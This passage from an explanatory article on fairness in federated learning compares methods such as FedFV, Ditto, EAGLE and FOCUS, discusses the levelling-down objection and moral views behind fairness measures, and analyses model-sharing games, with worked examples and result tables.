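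However, removing conflicts within a round can help on its own, though not reliably. In the original FedFV experiments on CIFAR-10, a version that did only this, without stored updates, raised average accuracy from 46.9% to 48.6% and accuracy on the worst 5% of devices from 19.8% to 28.3%. Adding stored updates raised these to 50.4% and 32.2%.

### What divided images can show about real devices

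Image datasets split artificially across simulated devices are useful for testing whether a method handles uneven participation and uneven classes, because researchers can vary both while holding everything else fixed. But they are a poor guide to how often accuracy can improve on all real devices at once. A picture of a cat has the same correct label on every simulated device, so one good enough model could be accurate on all of them. People who type the same words on a keyboard often want different next words, and better training can't remove that conflict.

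What the spread measures also depends on the heterogeneity. At the strongest heterogeneity, a device holds little more than one class, so its accuracy is roughly the model's accuracy on that class. The comparison there is largely about evening out accuracy between classes such as cats and trucks. At the mildest heterogeneity, much of the spread may be sampling error. If the 100 devices shared CIFAR-10's 10,000 standard test images equally, then at 10% participation sampling error would account for about four fifths of FedPCD's variance and three fifths of FedAvg's. At the strongest heterogeneity and 5% participation, it would account for only about a fifth of FedPCD's variance.

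The success of stored updates also depends on the size of the network. If 1,000 of 10 million phones took part in each round, updates from the current round and the previous ten would cover about 0.1% of the phones, far below the 43% or 69% in the experiment. Irshaid and colleagues acknowledge that FedPCD also doesn't work with cryptography that hides each device's update, because the server needs to see it. Hospitals could more easily accept that requirement, but if all of them take part in every round, there are no absent devices to include, and the comparison doesn't cover that case.

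### Giving each device its own model

Personalisation avoids part of the trade-off, because devices no longer have to share every parameter. Ditto, a 2021 method from some of the researchers behind q-FFL, trains a shared model $w$ in the usual way and also gives device $k$ a personal model $v_k$, which minimises

$$F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k - w\rVert^2.$$

The second term keeps the personal model close to the shared one. At $\lambda = 0$ the shared model has no effect on the personal one, and a very large $\lambda$ makes the two almost identical.

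In the 90/10 example with $w = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 2$, each of the ninety devices gets $v_k = 0.05$ and each of the other ten gets $v_k = 0.55$. The majority's loss falls from 0.01 to 0.0025 and the minority's from 0.81 to 0.2025. No single value of $w$ could lower both losses. The standard deviation of the losses also falls, from 0.24 to 0.06.

These are training losses, and a personal model can fit the quirks of a small dataset. Devices with more data may also gain more. If personalisation raises one device from 70% accuracy to 90% and another from 70% to 72%, both improve, but the variance rises from zero to 81 squared percentage points.

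Another option is to personalise only some layers, often the last ones. *Towards Layer-Wise Personalized Federated Learning* (2024) found that conflicts between devices don't increase steadily from the input layers to the output layers, so the last layers aren't always the best ones to personalise. The paper uses the number of conflicts in each layer to guide which ones to personalise.

Recent comparisons that include Ditto show little about its effect on the spread. Irshaid and colleagues report almost the same results for Ditto as for FedAvg, and on Fashion-MNIST the results are identical to every reported digit. They almost certainly scored Ditto's shared model, since its personal models would hardly have produced identical scores. Ditto trains the shared model just as FedAvg does, and on that dataset each device used all its data at every step, so there was no randomness in local training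 to make the results differ. Kasthuri Arachchige and colleagues, who also compared their method with Ditto in 2025, state that they assessed the global model.

Wang, Liu and Thuerey replaced the averaging step inside Ditto with CRAFT. Average accuracy rose by 6% on CIFAR-10 and 32% on CIFAR-100, relative to ordinary Ditto. They don't report the spread of accuracy across devices for this experiment. The more even results in the 2026 study of 25 healthcare centres are more direct evidence, but that study can't separate the effect of adapting the model to each centre from the effect of training together.

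## Should accuracy be equal when some devices have harder data?

Suppose two devices share a model that gives yes-or-no answers. On the first device, 30% of the recorded answers are wrong at random, so even a perfect model would score 70%. On the second, 5% are wrong, so a perfect model would score 95%. The two accuracies can be equal only if the second device's drops to 70% or lower, a loss of at least 25 points that doesn't help the first device's owner.

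In this case the perfect model serves both owners equally well. The variance of accuracy is 156 squared points, but all of it comes from errors in the labels. Other kinds of hard data do mean worse service. If the first device has a blurry camera and no model can identify more than 70% of its pictures, the accuracy figures look the same as before, but its owner gets more wrong answers.

### The limit on equal losses

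Erraji and colleagues state the general limit in terms of losses. Let $F_k^*$ be the lowest loss that any model of the chosen type can reach on device $k$. If a model has the same loss on every device, that loss can't be lower than the best achievable on the hardest device, so

$$F_k(w) \ge \max_j F_j^* \quad \text{for every device } k.$$

With the usual logarithmic loss, the lowest possible losses in the example are about 0.61 on the first device and 0.20 on the second. Making them equal would raise the second device's loss to at least 0.61. Its accuracy might still be 95%, because a model could reach that loss by giving its answers a probability of only 55%. The owner would then get correct answers with misleadingly low confidence, which matters if, for example, a doctor uses the confidence to decide which cases to check.

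### The levelling-down objection

Levelling down means reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off without helping the worse-off. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed it in the essay *Equality or Priority?* as an objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. That view implies that blinding everyone who can see would be better in at least one respect, because it would remove the inequality between sighted and blind people. Many people find it hard to believe that a change can be better in any respect if it benefits nobody.

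*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) applies the objection to methods that equalise results between demographic groups. Its example is an imagined system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers can reclassify some of the Black patients with the least certain predictions as high risk, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. A gap between the groups remains when further false alarms become unacceptable. The developers can still close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, but the system then misses more cancers among white patients without finding any more among Black patients.

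Software often takes this second step because most methods look for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality requirement. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these predictions. Lowering one group and raising the other therefore loses less accuracy than raising the worse-off group all the way. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap narrowed partly because results for the better-off group fell. Researchers often report only the size of the gap, which hides that fall.

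The objection applies to fewer cases in federated learning. The cancer system can treat the two groups differently, but a shared model has the same parameters on every device, so raising accuracy on one device often means lowering it on another. FedFV, for example, raised accuracy on shirts but lowered it on T-shirts. People can disagree about whether that trade is worthwhile, but it isn't levelling down. The objection does apply when the worst-off device can't improve further, as in the opening example, or when a method makes every device worse.

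### Replies to the objection

One reply is that Li and colleagues compare the spread only between models with similar average accuracy. Lowering the better device's accuracy to 70% to match the other's would reduce the average from 82.5% to 70%, so it would not count as fairer by their test.

This protection weakens as the number of devices grows. Suppose 99 devices can't exceed 70% accuracy and one reaches 95%. Lowering that one to 70% removes the spread but reduces the average by only 0.25 points, well within the 1% that Li and colleagues allowed in their experiments. The problem would be visible in the worst-10% accuracy, which would stay at 70%. A developer who wants to rule out levelling down should require that figure to rise as well.

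Another reply is that equality can have good effects even if it has no value in itself. Patients may lose trust in a hospital network if the quality of a diagnosis depends on which hospital they visit, and partners may leave a federation that mainly benefits others. Whether these effects justify a loss of accuracy depends on the federation. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down can weaken solidarity and stigmatise the group it is meant to help, and they conclude that developers can rarely justify levelling down.

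An egalitarian can also accept that levelling down is better in one respect but still oppose it overall, because equality is only one value among several. This is a reasonable answer to Parfit's objection, but it means that a developer can't choose a model only by how much its accuracy varies across devices.

### Moral views behind the measures

The common measures of fairness resemble different views in moral philosophy. Suppose a developer must choose one of three models for the two devices, the first of which has the blurry camera.

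| Measure | Model P: 70% and 90% | Model Q: 70% and 70% | Model R: 66% and 95% | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 70% | 80.5% | R |
| Variance (squared points) | 100 | 0 | 210 | Q |
| Sum of squared error rates | 0.100 | 0.180 | 0.118 | P |
| Accuracy on the worst device | 70% | 70% | 66% | P or Q |
| Devices with at least 65% | 2 | 2 | 2 | Any |

Maximising the average corresponds to utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total benefit. Minimising variance resembles egalitarianism because it involves comparing devices with one another, as egalitarians compare people. It favours Q over P even though no device does better under Q. The match is imperfect because many egalitarians object only to inequalities that people didn't choose, whereas variance is the same however a difference arose.

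The sum of squared error rates is like q-FFL with $q = 1$ and the error rate as the loss. It resembles the priority view, which Parfit described as an alternative to egalitarianism. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how anyone else is doing. Similarly, a device's extra weight in q-FFL depends only on its own loss. Making one device worse can never improve the objective by itself, so q-FFL, like the priority view, avoids the levelling-down objection. But loss is a poor measure of how badly off someone is, since wrong labels can raise a device's loss even if the model's answers serve its owner well.

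Minimax fairness resembles John Rawls's difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions and people's lifetime prospects, so the person whose phone has the worst keyboard predictions may not be among the least advantaged in his sense. Plain minimax also ranks P and Q equally, because their worst results are the same. Breaking ties by the next-worst device would select P.

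A minimum accuracy resembles the sufficiency view, on which what matters is that everyone has enough. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose something similar for demographic groups, with minimum acceptable rates that developers meet by raising results for the groups below them. A minimum makes most sense where a model is useless or dangerous below a certain accuracy, but it is hard to choose. A minimum of 65% doesn't distinguish between P, Q and R, and no model could reach 75% on the first device.

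### Carey and Wu's four options

Carey and Wu (2025), in *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification*, let the developer choose among four such views. They illustrate each with a network of three hospitals that train a model to classify brain tumours:

- **Rawlsian:** One rural hospital sees too few patients to train a good model, and the other two join mainly to help it.
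- **Egalitarian:** One hospital can't afford good scanners, but the network wants patients to get the same quality of care everywhere.
- **Desert:** All three have the same funding, but one chose to spend less on collecting good images. The network rewards the other two with better results.
- **Utilitarian:** Different tumours occur in different regions, and the hospitals want the highest overall accuracy.

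*Federated Fairness Analytics* (Dilley, Parra-Ullauri and colleagues, 2024) gives the desert option some support. It criticises definitions that treat uniform performance as fair even when a participant contributes nothing. It measures contribution with Shapley values, which average the difference a participant makes when it joins each possible group of the others. The number of groups doubles with every added participant, so the exact calculation is practical only for small federations.

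Carey and Wu use data quality instead. Each client first trains a model alone and calculates the model's average uncertainty, $v_k$, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several answers. The egalitarian option minimises $\sum_k v_k F_k$, which gives clients with noisy data more weight, while the utilitarian option minimises $\sum_k F_k/v_k$, which gives them less. The Rawlsian option minimises $\sum_k v_k F_k^{\beta+1}$ with a large $\beta$. The desert option uses a different power of each client's loss, chosen so that clients with cleaner data count for more.

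They tested the options with five clients on DirtyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits that includes ambiguous ones. The cleanest client had 19 batches of clear digits and one of ambiguous digits, and the noisiest had the reverse. The first column of results is for a separate test set of clear digits.

| Training | Clear digits | Noisiest client | Cleanest client | Standard deviation across clients |
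|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | – | 91.0% | 96.4% | – |
| FedAvg | 93.8% | 87.3% | 96.0% | 4.0 points |
| Utilitarian | 94.3% | 82.1% | 96.2% | 6.8 points |
| Egalitarian | 92.4% | 90.1% | 93.7% | 2.2 points |
| Rawlsian | 90.4% | 86.6% | 90.0% | 3.6 points |
| Desert | 88.2% | 64.7% | 95.6% | 13.3 points |

The utilitarian and egalitarian options did roughly what their names suggest, but the Rawlsian option left the noisiest client slightly worse off than under FedAvg. Carey and Wu still count this as a success because they score the noisiest client's change in accuracy minus the average change for the others. The others lost almost 7 points on average, so the score was positive. On CURE-TSR, a set of traffic-sign images, the noisiest client fell from 93.6% to 87.5% while the others lost about 14 points, which produced the highest Rawlsian score of any method. A method can therefore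 score well by making everyone worse off, as long as the noisiest client loses less than the others do on average. Rawls's principle concerns the absolute position of the worst-off, and by that standard AFL did better on the digits, with 91.2% for the noisiest client, and Carey and Wu's egalitarian option did better on the traffic signs, with 97.9%.

The desert option is even harder to defend. On the digits, it cut the noisiest client's accuracy by 22.6 points compared with FedAvg, but the cleanest client gained nothing. On the traffic signs, the noisiest client fell by 47 points, to 46.3%, and the cleanest gained 1.2. The view that good contributors deserve a reward doesn't justify penalizing the noisiest client so heavily when the cleanest gains so little. Carey and Wu measure desert by the correlation between clients' uncertainty and their accuracy, which was −0.93 on the digits. FedAvg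 reached −0.90 with far smaller differences in accuracy, because correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps.

The framework is useful for showing that developers need to choose among the four views, and Carey and Wu don't claim that any of them is best. They acknowledge that uncertainty may be a poor guide to advantage or contribution, for example when data is extremely noisy. Uncertainty also can't distinguish the second hospital case from the third, because a hospital that couldn't afford a good scanner and one that chose not to buy one may produce equally blurry images.

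### Equal loss gaps

Erraji and colleagues propose comparing each device with what it could achieve alone. A device's loss gap is its loss under the shared model minus the lowest loss it could reach with its own data:

$$r_k(w) = F_k(w) - F_k^*$$

Under this definition, a model is fairer when the variance of these gaps is smaller. In the 90/10 example from earlier sections, every device could reach a loss of zero, so equal losses meant equal gaps. The two differ when one device has harder data. Suppose the first device's loss is $0.5 + (1-w)^2$, where the 0.5 comes from noise that no model can remove, and the second's is $w^2$.

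| Aim | $w$ | Loss on device 1 | Loss on device 2 | Gap on device 1 | Gap on device 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| q-FFL with $q = 1$ | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Minimax | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

Minimax fairness moves $w$ from 0.5 to 0.75, toward the first device's preferred value of 1, only because that device has noise that training can't affect. Equalizing the gaps leaves $w$ at 0.5, halfway between the two devices' preferred values.

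Their algorithm, EAGLE, adds the variance of the gaps to the average loss as a penalty:

$$\min_w\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} F_k(w) + 2\lambda\, V(r_1, \dots, r_m)$$

Here $V$ is the variance with $m-1$ in the denominator, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Differentiating gives device $k$ the weight $1 + \frac{4\lambda m}{m-1}(r_k - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average gap.

1. Before federated training, each device trains a model on its own data to estimate $F_k^*$.
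2. In each round, each device measures its current gap and sends it to the server.
3. The device trains the shared model locally, multiplying every step by the weight the server last calculated for it.
4. The server averages the resulting models and calculates new weights from the gaps. In practice it also rescales the weights so that their overall size stays constant.

The server needs every device's gap in every round, so EAGLE suits hospitals better than phones.

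### How well EAGLE and FOCUS work

Erraji and colleagues first tested EAGLE on three artificial clients whose data differed in difficulty, with best possible accuracies of about 99.8%, 76% and 56%. AFL and q-FFL with $q = 5$ favoured the two harder clients and raised the loss on the easiest, while EAGLE kept the gap between each client's result and its best possible result similar across clients.

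The strongest result on real images came from EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided very unevenly among ten clients. With a convolutional network and $\lambda = 1$, the variance of the gaps fell from 0.047 under FedAvg to 0.013, and the largest gap fell from 0.29 to 0.06. Accuracy stayed at 84.4%. q-FFL with $q = 1$ reduced the variance to 0.028, with an accuracy of 83.5%. The results varied a lot across the four repetitions, especially FedAvg's largest gap, but the variance does seem to have fallen.

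The results on DirtyMNIST were less favourable. The share of ambiguous digits varied across the five clients, from none to all. A negative gap means the shared model did better than the client's own model on data held back from training.

| Method | Largest gap | Smallest gap | Variance of gaps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −0.083 | −0.877 | 0.081 | 88.9% |
| AFL | −0.016 | −0.822 | 0.083 | 88.2% |
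| EAGLE, $\lambda = 0.3$ | −0.099 | −0.896 | 0.086 | 89.7% |
| EAGLE, $\lambda = 0.7$ | −0.076 | −0.787 | 0.067 | 87.8% |
| EAGLE, $\lambda = 1$ | −0.002 | −0.506 | 0.034 | 84.3% |
| EAGLE, $\lambda = 3$ | 0.322 | 0.140 | 0.005 | 81.8% |

No setting of $\lambda$ both improved the worst gap and reduced the variance compared with FedAvg. At $\lambda = 3$ the variance almost disappeared, but every client was worse off than the worst-off client had been under FedAvg, and all five would have done better alone. Erraji and colleagues acknowledge that a large $\lambda$ causes levelling down. As with the variance penalty on losses, the cause is negative weights, which with five clients and $\lambda = 3$ go to any client whose gap is more than 0.067 below the average. Aiming for equal gaps removes one cause of levelling down, the demand that easy data produce results as poor as hard data, but a method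 can still equalize the gaps by making every client worse off.

The idea of comparing devices by their gaps came from an earlier method, *FOCUS*, which Chu, Xie and colleagues (2022) developed to protect participants with good data. They worry that a hospital with detailed, carefully labelled scans would have little reason to join a federation that held it to the accuracy of hospitals with poor scans. They define a device's gap as its loss minus the lowest loss any model could reach with unlimited data of the same kind, and they measure unfairness by the largest difference between any two devices' gaps.

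FOCUS trains several models instead of one. Each device gives every model a weight, which is higher when the model has a lower loss on the device's data. The server trains each model mainly on the devices that give it a high weight. To make a prediction, a device averages the models' outputs using its own weights. Devices with similar data therefore end up sharing a model, which avoids some of the conflicts that a single model can't resolve.

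Chu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR photographs divided among ten devices, three of which had every picture upside down.

| Method | Average accuracy | Largest difference in gaps |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 65.4% | 1.115 |
| AFL | 66.1% | 0.595 |
| q-FFL, $q = 1$ | 59.2% | 0.473 |
| q-FFL, $q = 10$ | 12.1% | 0.379 |
| FOCUS | 68.8% | 0.360 |

FOCUS did best on both measures, though its several models gave it an advantage over methods with only one. On restaurant and film reviews its lead was tiny: its difference in gaps was 0.047, against 0.049 for AFL. The result for q-FFL with $q = 10$ shows that a model can have a small difference in gaps and still be useless, since guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy.

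### Problems with loss gaps

Nobody knows a device's lowest possible loss exactly, and the estimates can be poor. In the $q = 10$ test, the average and highest losses were both 2.526, so all devices had practically the same loss. The remaining difference of 0.379 must come from the estimates. Upside-down photographs are no harder to learn than upright ones if a model trains only on them. The estimate for the upside-down group was probably worse because it used data from three devices instead of seven. FOCUS's score of 0.360 is about as large, so estimation error may account for much of it too.

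Erraji and colleagues stop local training when the loss on the training data levels off, by which time a model may have overfitted a small dataset. When they divided EMNIST almost evenly among ten clients, a linear shared model had a loss 2.1 to 2.6 lower than the clients' own models. A difference of 2.1 means that the clients' own models typically assigned the right answer about an eighth of the probability that the shared model did. The clients held nearly identical mixes of characters, so the variation in these differences mostly reflects chance in their samples and training.

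A device with little data can also look well served by the shared model because the model it would train alone is so poor. Suppose device A would reach 92% alone and gets 88% from the shared model, while device B has only 50 examples, would reach 55% alone, and gets 65%. Erraji and colleagues compare the shared model with what each device could do alone. By that measure A loses 4 points and B gains 10, so a method that equalises gaps would shift weight toward A. The definition in FOCUS, by Chu and colleagues, measures how far the model falls short of what the data allows. If B's data is as easy as A's, and B could also reach 92% with enough examples, then B is 27 points below what is possible and A is 4 points below, so this definition would shift weight toward B.

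Poor data may itself result from injustice. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that pulse oximeters overestimated blood oxygen in patients from minority groups during the COVID-19 pandemic, which delayed their treatment. The lowest possible loss will be high at a hospital that relies on such readings, and a method based on loss gaps will treat that loss as the hospital's baseline. The hospital's patients could then get much worse predictions than patients elsewhere, even if the gaps are equal.

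Equalising losses instead wouldn't solve this problem, because no weighting of the devices can recover information that the oximeter didn't record. It would only make predictions worse at the other hospitals. The remedy is better equipment, or better labels if those are the cause. A small gap with a high loss is a sign that a device needs them, so developers should report the loss or accuracy alongside the gap.

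### Participants who can leave

A hospital can refuse to join a federation that gives it a worse model than its own. *Fairness in model-sharing games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021) studies how unequal errors can become when participants have this choice, and compares two ideals of fairness. Egalitarian fairness limits the ratio between any two participants' errors, which suits cases where some have less data because they lack resources. Proportional fairness lets errors vary inversely with the amount of data, so a participant with a third as much data can have three times the error. This suits cases where some have less data because they made less effort.

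In their mathematical model, each participant wants to estimate an average, such as the infection rate in its own town. Participant $k$ has $n_k$ samples, $\mu$ is the typical noise in a sample, and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the true averages differ between participants. Alone, its expected squared error is $\mu/n_k$. If everyone uses one shared estimate, weighted by data size, the error becomes

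$$\frac{\mu}{N} + \sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_{i\ne k} n_i^2 + (N-n_k)^2}{N^2},$$

where $N$ is the total number of samples. The first term shrinks as participants pool more data. The second is the cost of using an estimate that partly describes other towns. These errors are distances from the true average, so they already exclude the noise in individual samples, much as a loss gap does.

The table uses Donahue and Kleinberg's example, with $\mu = 10$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and a small participant with six samples.

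| Large participant's samples | Small participant's error: alone / shared | Large participant's error: alone / shared | Ratio of shared errors | Ratio of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.67 / 1.57 | 0.500 / 0.491 | 3.19 | 3.33 |
| 30 | 1.67 / 1.67 | 0.333 / 0.333 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 40 | 1.67 / 1.73 | 0.250 / 0.251 | 6.89 | 6.67 |

When the larger participant has 20 samples, both participants gain from sharing, and their errors are less unequal than their amounts of data. With 40, both would do better alone. Donahue and Kleinberg prove more generally that if nobody would do better alone, a participant with half as much data as another has at most twice the error under a shared model, and likewise for other ratios. The same limit always holds when each participant gets its own best-weighted combination of everyone's estimates.

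They also prove an egalitarian limit. If the largest participant has at most $c\,\mu/\sigma^2$ samples, no participant's error can be more than $2c + 1$ times another's. In the first row, $c = 2$, so the limit is 5, while the actual ratio is 3.19. The limit is loose for participants with a lot of data. In this model, the participant with fewer samples always has the higher error.

Their earlier paper, *Model-sharing Games* (2020), found that when participants have large datasets of equal size, and those who train together must share one model, the only stable outcome is for each to train alone. By the formula, sharing reduces everyone's error only if each participant has fewer than $\mu/\sigma^2$ samples, which is 10 in the example. Above that size, the extra data from sharing can't make up for the differences between participants.

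These results assume equally noisy data on average, so they describe differences in the amount of data better than differences in its difficulty. But the option of leaving also limits how much accuracy a fairness method can take from a participant with easy data. In the opening example, the second device's owner would have no reason to accept 70% if a separate model could reach 95%. Carey and Wu's desert option instead gives the noisiest client a reason to leave, since it got 64.7% on the digits and could have had 91.0% alone. Phone owners rarely know how well a separate model would work for them, so this matters mainly for federations of hospitals or companies.
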